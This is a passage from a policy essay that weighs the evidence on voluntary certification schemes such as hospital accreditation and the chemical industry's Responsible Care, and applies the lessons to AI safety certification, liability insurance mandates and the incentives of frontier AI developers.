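American hospitals that want Medicare payments can choose between private accreditation and a state inspection, so researchers can compare the two. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa, Feyman et al., 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using data on about 4.2 million patients aged 65 or older, according to Healthcare Dive.

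Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2 percent at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6 percent at state-inspected hospitals, a difference that was not statistically significant. After common operations, 2.4 percent of patients in each group died within 30 days. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients, 22.4 percent compared with 23.2 percent, but patients rated state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. Crist reports that hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, the best-known accreditor, did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

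This comparison is weak evidence against accreditation in general, because every hospital in the comparison group also had to pass a government inspection, and the two kinds of check may have become similar. It is better evidence that private accreditation adds little to a government inspection, although it could have missed a benefit if accredited hospitals treated sicker patients than the data showed.

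Pellegrini (2019) replied that 135 of 170 published studies with a statistical analysis favoured accreditation or certification, and only four were negative. He also argued, reasonably, that studies should measure the outcomes that accreditation is meant to improve. But the count shows little about how well the studies dealt with selection, and many simple comparisons can share the same bias. Journals may also be more willing to publish positive results.

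The evidence for Cyber Essentials, the British cybersecurity certificate, has this problem too. The British government has said that organisations with the scheme's controls make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but the figure appears to come from a simple comparison of organisations with and without the controls. Some small organisations may also forget that the certificate came with insurance and so never make a claim.

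A better study would compare claims before and after certification at suppliers that got certified because a government contract required it with claims over the same period at similar suppliers without such contracts. Suppliers with these contracts had less choice about joining, so the comparison would be better evidence of what the certificate achieved.

### Responsible Care before outside audits

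Researchers have studied Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's programme, unusually closely, partly because American plants must report their toxic emissions to the government every year. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

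Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began. The industry then cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap widened after 1990, when non-members began improving faster and members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have helped non-members improve by drawing outsiders' attention to them.

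The evidence that members improved more slowly is fairly fragile. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier. The safer conclusion is that membership did not make firms improve faster.

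Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for selection. Their method relies on companies joining as a whole. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the programme then costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to be in the programme too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme should show the effect of membership. The method fails if Dow also uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, though that would tend to make the programme look better than it was.

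"Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution? Responsible Care in the chemical industry", published in 2013, covers plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

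The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. Matching gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15 percent from the same starting point. Both methods point to fewer accidents, but a scheme owner who quoted only the larger number would overstate how much is known.

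A programme without penalties seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Members had their own reasons to use good advice about preventing explosions, but cutting pollution would often have cost them money for little return.

### Responsible Care after outside audits

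The chemical association gradually added outside checks. In 1996 it began sending teams from other companies to review members, but these visits were not audits. In 1992 a campaign group tested the programme's promise of openness by phoning 192 plants and asking nine questions about their policies. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the test in 1998, a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information the programme required.

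In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care answered King and Lenox's criticism by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. In June 2002 the association approved outside certification for all members. Certification became compulsory in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first round.

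Two studies then compared members with other chemical firms before and after the change. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no significant effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years. An earlier draft of the emissions study reportedly found an improvement, so the published result may depend on the choice of method.

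The accident study could easily have missed a real benefit because accidents were rare. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), an earlier draft with a larger sample, counted only 150 accidents in 16 years, about 55 of them at members' plants. At that rate, members would have had around 20 accidents in the six years after certification became compulsory. Even if certification had prevented a third of them, the difference would have been hard to distinguish from chance. Li and colleagues also suggest that non-members had caught up by then, or that plants already had enough reasons of their own to prevent accidents.

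Researchers had to guess which firms belonged to the programme between 2002 and 2004, because the association refused to tell them despite repeated calls and emails. If the association had been confident in its results, it would have had little reason to withhold the list.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that third parties now audit nearly 1,200 member facilities, and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6 percent and greenhouse gas intensity 14 percent since 2017. Without figures for similar non-members, readers cannot tell whether the programme contributed to these reductions.

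King and Lenox blamed Responsible Care's early results on its lack of sanctions, and the later studies suggest that adding auditors doesn't make up for that. Auditors could find that a plant fell short, but the plant still didn't risk losing an important customer or its insurance. In Gujarat, where honest audits did reduce pollution, the regulator receiving the reports could close a plant. Responsible Care is only one programme, and it doesn't show how much a strong sanction would have achieved. But its record is a good reason not to expect much from an AI certificate that a developer can lose without losing any business.

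The programme helped protect the industry's reputation, as Barnett and King found, even though it apparently didn't make members pollute less. Higher share prices or better opinion polls would therefore be poor evidence that an AI scheme makes firms safer.

### A measurement plan for an AI scheme

Measurement is easiest to plan before the scheme issues its first certificate, because nobody can recreate a baseline later. The scheme should ask vendors for two years of incident records when they apply. For an agent that issues refunds, these might include unauthorised payments, leaks of customer data and actions outside its permissions. Vendors should also report how many conversations or transactions the agent handled, so that a growing vendor doesn't appear to become more dangerous just because its agent handles more of them. Many agents will be less than two years old, and their vendors can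 supply the records they have.

A new scheme will probably have too few auditors for all the vendors that apply. It can use the shortage to run an experiment by drawing lots to decide who goes first. Half the vendors start immediately, and the other half wait a year while continuing to report incidents. Because the order is random, the two groups should be about equally careful at the start. The waiting vendors may begin to prepare early, which would make the measured effect too small, but that problem is much less serious than letting the most careful vendors go first.

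The experiment needs enough incidents as well as enough vendors. The table shows roughly how many incidents the waiting group must have for an 80 percent chance of detecting a given improvement. It assumes that the two groups are the same size and that incidents happen independently.

| Fall in incidents that certification causes | Incidents needed in the waiting group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50 |
| 28%, as in Ontario | 175 |
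| 20% | 350 |
| 10% | 1,500 |

If each vendor has three incidents a year, a scheme with 120 vendors would have 180 incidents a year in the waiting group, just enough to detect an improvement as large as Ontario's. A scheme with 20 vendors would have 30, too few to reliably detect even a halving of incidents. If many vendors use the same underlying model, their incidents won't be independent, and the scheme would need considerably more data.

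Certified vendors will probably keep better logs, so their reported incidents may rise even as their agents become safer. To correct for this, the scheme could run the same unannounced tests on agents from certified and uncertified vendors every quarter. For example, a tester could try to extract another customer's data, and the result wouldn't depend on the vendor's record-keeping. Vendors should agree to these tests when they apply for certification.

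Evaluators can also compare vendors that narrowly failed with vendors that narrowly passed. Suppose the pass mark is 70 out of 100. A vendor that scores 68 on the first visit is probably about as careful as one that scores 72, but only the second gets the certificate and its benefits. If their safety records diverge afterwards, the certificate is a likely cause. This works only if auditors don't raise borderline scores to let vendors pass.

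Many failed vendors will fix their problems and pass later, so researchers should group vendors by their first score. The comparison also doesn't measure improvements that passing and failing vendors both made while preparing, so it can't replace the lottery. It is only possible if each applicant agrees to report incidents for two years, whatever the result. Otherwise the weakest vendors will disappear from the data, as some airlines did after a preparatory visit for IOSA.

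Insurers can supply the remaining evidence. Each year they should publish the number of certified and uncertified AI companies they insure, how much cover those companies have, and the number and size of their claims. Splitting the figures by test score would show whether better scores predict smaller losses. Insurers may not want competitors to see their figures, but an independent body could pool the data and publish only totals. In exchange, the scheme could offer insurers the audit scores, which they want.

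Insurance claims are a useful check on the vendors' own reports, because a company that wants to be paid has to tell its insurer what happened. But claims leave out harm that no policy covers, they vary with how much insurance a company buys, and large ones can take years to settle.

Outside researchers should do the analysis, with access to the list of members, the dates they joined and left, and the version of the standard each one met. Before the results arrive, the scheme's owner should publish the method and the main comparison it plans to make, so that nobody can pick the most favorable outcome afterward and advertise only that. It should also say in advance what it will do if certified vendors are no safer, such as replacing the requirements that don't predict incidents.

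A scheme for a handful of frontier developers can't use most of these methods. Five members are too few for a useful lottery, and the worst accidents may never happen even if every developer is careless. The scheme's owner can still count near misses, repeat the same tests each year and record which weaknesses the developers fixed only after an auditor found them. That would show whether the audits changed anything inside the companies, but not how much the risk of a catastrophe had fallen.

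## Judge whether these benefits could move the largest AI developers

A certificate can win a small vendor its most important customer, but the largest AI developers already have plenty of customers and enough money to cover ordinary losses without insurance. They would adopt a shared standard only if it brought a benefit they couldn't easily get elsewhere, or if the law required it.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are fairly hopeful about voluntary initiatives, concluding that they can apply developers' own expertise and resources to emerging risks. They use regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories to draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, which they qualify before applying them to AI. From these lessons they derive five recommendations for industry groups, including the Frontier Model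 Forum, and two for national regulators.

But they chose two industries in which such groups had been key to improving safety, so their cases can't show how often voluntary schemes fail. Responsible Care, which apparently didn't make its members pollute less, would have been a useful third case. The lessons also apply to AI developers only if they face similar pressures.

### What airlines and reactors have that AI lacks

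| Condition | Airlines | US nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on one another | They sell seats on one another's flights | They help pay for one another's accidents | Weak; most are rivals |
| Agreed standards | International rules that auditors can check | Federal rules and INPO inspections | Disputed and changing quickly |
| Accident data | Decades of accidents and confidential reports | Incident reports from similar plants | Few and mostly voluntary |
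| Shared reputation | Demand falls after fatal crashes | Very strong after Three Mile Island | Plausible but untested |
| Regulator able to stop operations | Yes | Yes | None in the US with a comparable general power |

The biggest difference between airlines and frontier AI developers is probably that the developers don't depend on one another. United could drop Thai Airways as a partner because it sold seats on Thai's planes. Most frontier developers have no such partner to drop, because they don't put their names on one another's work. Microsoft, which builds products on OpenAI's models, is one exception.

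Setting standards for certification is also difficult. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats aviation as a useful model but points out that AI capabilities change quickly, so what an audit before release must cover keeps changing. Researchers also disagree more about what an AI test should measure than engineers do about whether an aircraft is fit to fly.

Aviation has a good system for collecting reports of near misses. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, and prompt reporting brings limited immunity. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by the former UN official and pilot Gabriel Accascina, compares this system with SAFE, the Linux Foundation's proposed exchange for AI incidents. Accascina's main objection is that the participating organisations, not a neutral public body like NASA, would control SAFE. A reader added that an AI regulator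 would depend on what developers volunteer, whereas radar can detect an aircraft whether or not the pilot files a report. An audit that included developers' logs would partly solve this problem.

Airlines and manufacturers also study safety data together. By contrast, AI companies appear to work on safety individually and mostly react to mistakes, according to Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*. This slightly understates their cooperation, since the Frontier Model Forum runs an information-sharing programme. But *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives a good reason to expect too little cooperation: a developer that prepares the industry for a failure bears the whole burden, while everyone shares the benefit.

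Shared reputation might change this. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. Trout thinks AI developers face a similar risk, although no AI accident has yet tested the idea. But fear for an industry's reputation doesn't always make it more open. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge, and other nuclear operators pressed them to settle.

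Those operators also had a regulator that could close their plants. In August 2026 the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models, but it didn't publish the document, the tests or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

### What developers have joined and endorsed

The Frontier Model Forum has working groups on biology, cyberattacks, nuclear risks, security and developers' safety frameworks. It also runs a safety research fund and publishes technical reports, but its website lists no certification programme. Trout thinks it could be the "germ" of an AI version of INPO, though with a very long way to go. Its reports could become the basis of a standard, but so far members don't have to pass an audit against one.

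In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has four points and emphasises independent audits and strong internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes much of it but notes that it is voluntary and leads towards self-regulation. A company that broke a "morally binding" promise might be embarrassed, but it wouldn't automatically lose customers or insurance.

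A more ambitious plan would create an industry body modeled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it was working on this with the other two companies. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027.

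The AI companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. That matters because FINRA's power comes from the law, which requires most US brokers that deal with the public to join and puts a federal agency in charge of overseeing it. The companies haven't said how their version would enforce its rules, and a developer could presumably leave and keep selling. Unless something kept non-members out of the market, the scheme would resemble Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, but with better auditors.

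Developers have also endorsed rules that would bind their rivals as well as themselves. OpenAI supports the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues that the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing that no company can match. Although endorsing a bill commits a developer to little while the bill is in committee, the support may well be sincere. A developer that fears falling behind if it alone is careful has a reason to want the same rule for its rivals.

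The largest AI developers have endorsed much more insurance than they have bought. No frontier developer appears to have announced insurance large enough to cover a catastrophe. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

### What a discount is worth to a rich company

The largest companies buy at most about $20 billion of liability and property cover, spread over several policies, which Trout takes as the ceiling of commercial insurance. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have yearly revenues in the hundreds of billions and could pay that much themselves. OpenAI would probably have had to raise new capital to pay a $20 billion judgment in 2025. Although investors valued it at $300 billion that March, it was losing money and expected about $13 billion of revenue for the year.

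Suppose a developer with $13 billion of annual revenue could buy the full $20 billion of cover for 10 percent of the limit, or $2 billion a year. A 10 percent discount for certification would save it $200 million, which is less than six days of revenue. If the audit delayed a new model and cost the developer a fifth of one month's revenue, the loss would exceed the saving. The discount would matter less as revenue grew.

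Nobody offers such a policy. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk, for a premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but that the market would probably fail for coverage much above $500 million. On a $500 million policy with a 10 percent premium, the same discount would save $5 million, or a little over three hours of revenue.

As with smaller firms, a discount can't reflect losses above the policy limit. Suppose a precaution halves the yearly chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and a court could collect $50 billion from the developer. That sum is well below the developer's valuation, because much of that value depends on future profits that a catastrophe might destroy. The table shows what the precaution is worth each year. All its figures are invented except the $20 billion limit.

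| Yearly value of the precaution | $15 billion accident | $200 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| To everyone together | $7.5 million | $100 million |
| To the developer without insurance | $7.5 million | $25 million |
| To the developer with $20 billion of cover, if the premium ignores the precaution | $0 | $25 million |
| To the developer with $20 billion of cover, if the premium reflects the precaution | $7.5 million | $35 million |

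For the smaller accident, insurance does harm unless the insurer notices the precaution and lowers the premium in response. For the larger one, such a discount raises the developer's incentive from $25 million to $35 million. A precaution that cost $60 million a year would still be worth taking for society but not for the developer.

A rich developer may prefer to insure itself. If insurers pay out about half of premiums in claims, a company that can bear its own losses saves the other half by not buying insurance. It can also set up a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Alphabet and Microsoft already have captives. A captive can satisfy a customer or law that requires an insurance policy, but the parent still bears every loss, and no outsider can refuse cover or raise the price.

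Self-insurance avoids moral hazard, because the company still pays for its own accidents. But it doesn't cover harm that exceeds the company's assets, and it leaves the people who want to release the model to judge its risk.

### Why Trout thinks developers are careless

Trout's framework has two steps. The first is to identify what makes firms take too little care when they have no insurance. The second is to judge whether an insurer would correct those problems enough to outweigh moral hazard.

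Weil treats judgment-proofness as the main problem, and Trout had done the same in earlier work. He changed his mind after looking at the companies' finances. Would Sam Altman or Elon Musk behave very differently, he asks, if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents? He suspects not, and thinks other causes matter at least as much:

- Developers are racing for a market that their leaders describe as decisive for humanity. For a startup, falling behind is a more immediate threat than a rare accident.
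- Safety research is expensive at the start and helps competitors who didn't pay for it.
- A careless developer damages the reputation of the whole industry but bears only part of the cost.
- The government may rescue an industry that it considers vital.
- Founders tend to be overconfident, and the company that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

Good intentions don't remove these problems. Suppose five well-meaning developers each have a 5 percent chance of judging a dangerous model safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one releases it is 23 percent, an example of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

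Trout cites several pieces of evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks, including news reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't measure how much developers ought to spend. Competition already pushes developers to fix faults that customers notice, such as false answers, so insurance can help most with rare accidents that hurt other people.

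### When an insurer would do more good than harm

The second step depends on who buys the insurance, who sells it and what it covers. The most promising seller is a mutual like NEIL, which has a few large customers and could lose a lot on each. An insurer that has the whole market also keeps more of the benefit from its own safety research.

Liability law also affects whether insurers try to prevent harm. Under a negligence rule, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer of the whole industry can limit claims by keeping everyone's standards low. Under strict liability, the insurer gains more from preventing accidents than from arguing about whether the company was careful. Ball's proposal to shield certified developers from lawsuits over misuse conflicts with this incentive. The protection might well persuade a rich developer to join a scheme, but insurers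 would have no reason to prevent harm from misuse if nobody could sue over it.

Trout's conditions also exclude many risks. Insurers struggle with crimes, with harm that appears decades later, such as disease from asbestos, and with dangers nobody has thought of. For example, life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but business interruption insurers, most of which had not considered a long lockdown, lost heavily.

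### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

Trout doubts that developers will buy the right insurance voluntarily, so he wants a law that requires it. He compares two versions.

| Feature | The version Trout rejects | The version Trout favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and users of AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many, including small product faults | Named catastrophic risks |
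| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Widely allowed | None for weapons of mass destruction or critical infrastructure |
| Pure captives | Allowed | Barred |

Under the broad version, insurers would probably exclude catastrophes, and the richest companies would use their captives (insurers they own). The narrow version would require cover that nobody currently sells. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and threaten to make existing insurers create a more expensive joint pool if developers didn't. Either way, developers would probably end up with one specialised insurer.

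The mutual could make certification a condition of cover, as NEIL does with membership of INPO, and this would matter more than a discount. At 8 percent of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $160 million a year. In the earlier example about joining, the large developer's costs of certification exceeded its benefits by $90 million a year, even after a $2 million saving on insurance. A 25 percent discount would raise that saving to $40 million and cut the shortfall to $52 million. But if the law barred uninsured developers from releasing frontier models, and the only insurer required a certificate, the developer would have to join.

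Trout has a stake in the subject because he works at AIUC, whose business depends on demand for AI insurance. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research, and AIUC didn't fund it. The proposal also doesn't obviously promote AIUC, since it would give the new business to a mutual or a pool, and Trout sees little need for government to intervene in the market for small and medium product accidents, where AIUC operates.

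### Three objections to the mandate

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can price AI risks well enough to reward safer companies. Trout replies that a government agency would also struggle, that a mutual insurer could borrow engineers from its members, and that an insurer can require a safeguard without knowing exactly what it is worth. Even a crude premium based on the size of a company's operations would make risky activity more expensive.

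The point about requiring safeguards is convincing, and a certificate would be most useful there. The point about crude premiums is weaker. A premium of $120 million to $200 million is about 1 to 1.5 percent of revenue for a developer earning $13 billion, which seems far too little to slow a race that its leaders consider decisive. If the premium depends only on size, a certified developer also pays as much as a careless one of the same size. Borrowed engineers would bring knowledge that outsiders lack, but they would be judging their employers or their employers' competitors.

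Another objection is that insurers would lobby to limit their customers' liability. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people are also influential, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little influence from insurers. These answers concern ordinary insurers, but a mutual owned by the largest AI developers would share its owners' political interests. Trout's analysis suggests such a mutual might resist higher standards under a negligence rule. The objection remains strong unless lawmakers settle the liability rules before they create the mutual.

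Finally, private regulation might discourage governments from building their own expertise. Trout says this concern needs a paper of its own, but argues that private and government regulation can support each other. The threat of government action keeps private regulators strict, and governments can later adopt standards that insurers have tried out. The nuclear record supports him, because INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom had far more effect after the federal regulator closed the plant.

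Private regulation needs outside support, but the federal government chose voluntary commitments in 2026, before any mandate existed. As a result, there is little federal AI safety regulation for private schemes to displace, and little threat to make developers comply with them. A mandate would work better alongside a public body that could suspend a model, a power the FRONTIER Act would create.

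### Losses too large for any insurer

A tail risk is a very unlikely loss so large that neither the firm nor its insurer could pay for it. In the earlier example, a $200 billion accident uses up the insurer's $20 billion and the developer's $50 billion, and victims or taxpayers bear the remaining $130 billion. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how scholars have looked to nuclear law for answers, including compulsory insurance, limits on liability and government guarantees.

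One answer is shared residual liability, which Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed for AI in 2025. Under this scheme, the other developers pay what remains. If five of them split the $130 billion, each owes $26 billion. A precaution that halves the chance of the accident then saves those five $65 million a year between them. It also saves the careless developer $35 million, so the industry saves the full $100 million that the precaution is worth to society. The industry as a whole then has the right incentive, provided that each company can pay $26 billion and that the five can make the careless developer take the precaution.

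US nuclear operators have had a duty of this kind since Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act in 1975. They pay only after an accident. Trout points out that they didn't create a mutual or an effective safety body until after the Three Mile Island accident four years later, and concludes that a distant bill may not change behaviour as much as a premium paid in advance. That is plausible, but the bill was then at most $5 million per reactor, and a possible bill of $26 billion would get more attention.

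Under a public backstop, the government would pay instead. To limit the moral hazard, Trout has proposed that the government charge premiums based on risk, which would act like a tax on risk. If the chance of having to pay $130 billion in a given year is 1 in 1,000, the fair premium is $130 million a year, and the precaution would halve it. But if the chance is 1 in 100, the fair premium is $1.3 billion, and nobody knows which estimate is closer. Trout suggests that prediction markets might eventually help estimate the chance. A government that wants its AI industry to grow would also be under pressure to choose the lower estimate.

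Courts could also award punitive damages for near misses, as Weil proposed in a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk. A near miss is an accident that does modest harm but shows that the developer was running a much larger risk. Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which nobody could pay for, and a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million. A $10 billion award after a near miss would make the developer's expected cost equal to that loss, and the developer would still exist to pay the award.

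To apply this idea, a court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has also discouraged punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation, and this one might be thousands of times larger. Worse, a developer that could lose $10 billion by disclosing a near miss would have a strong reason to hide it, whereas aviation learns from near misses by encouraging pilots to report them. Awards would have to be lower for developers that reported promptly, and an auditor would need access to the logs of those that didn't.

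### Competition law and developers outside the scheme

Frontier developers can't simply agree among themselves to enforce a standard. If three of them persuaded cloud companies or insurers to refuse an uncertified rival, a court might treat this as an illegal boycott, even if the rival's model was dangerous. Competition authorities would have good reason to look closely, because large companies can write safety rules that small ones can't afford to follow.

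Trout argues that a mandate would solve this by giving the mutual government approval. It would do so reliably only if the law specified which forms of cooperation it allowed. Members need to share incident reports, test methods and audit results, but they don't need to discuss prices or release dates. The law could also open membership to every qualifying developer on equal terms and give anyone refused a certificate the right to appeal to a public body.

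A voluntary scheme cannot bind developers that don't join, and an accident at one of them could still damage the members' reputation. A mandate could apply to every developer above a certain size that offers a model in the United States, including foreign developers. It would be hard to enforce against a foreign company with no American assets, although regulators could stop American businesses from selling its model.

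Open-weight models are an even harder case, because anyone can download the files and run them on their own computers. Most of the tools in a certification scheme depend on the developer keeping control of the model. An airline that fails its renewal comes off the registry. A developer that fails could stop offering its model online, but it couldn't recall files that thousands of people have copied. Users can also remove the safeguards that the auditor tested. An insurer would have to charge at release for all the harm the model might do for years afterwards, and insurers handle such long-lasting risks badly.

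Cloud companies and business customers could still ask for a certificate before hosting or buying a product built on an open-weight model, which would cover much of the commercial use. This wouldn't affect a criminal who runs the model privately, so auditors have to test open-weight models before release and with their safeguards removed.
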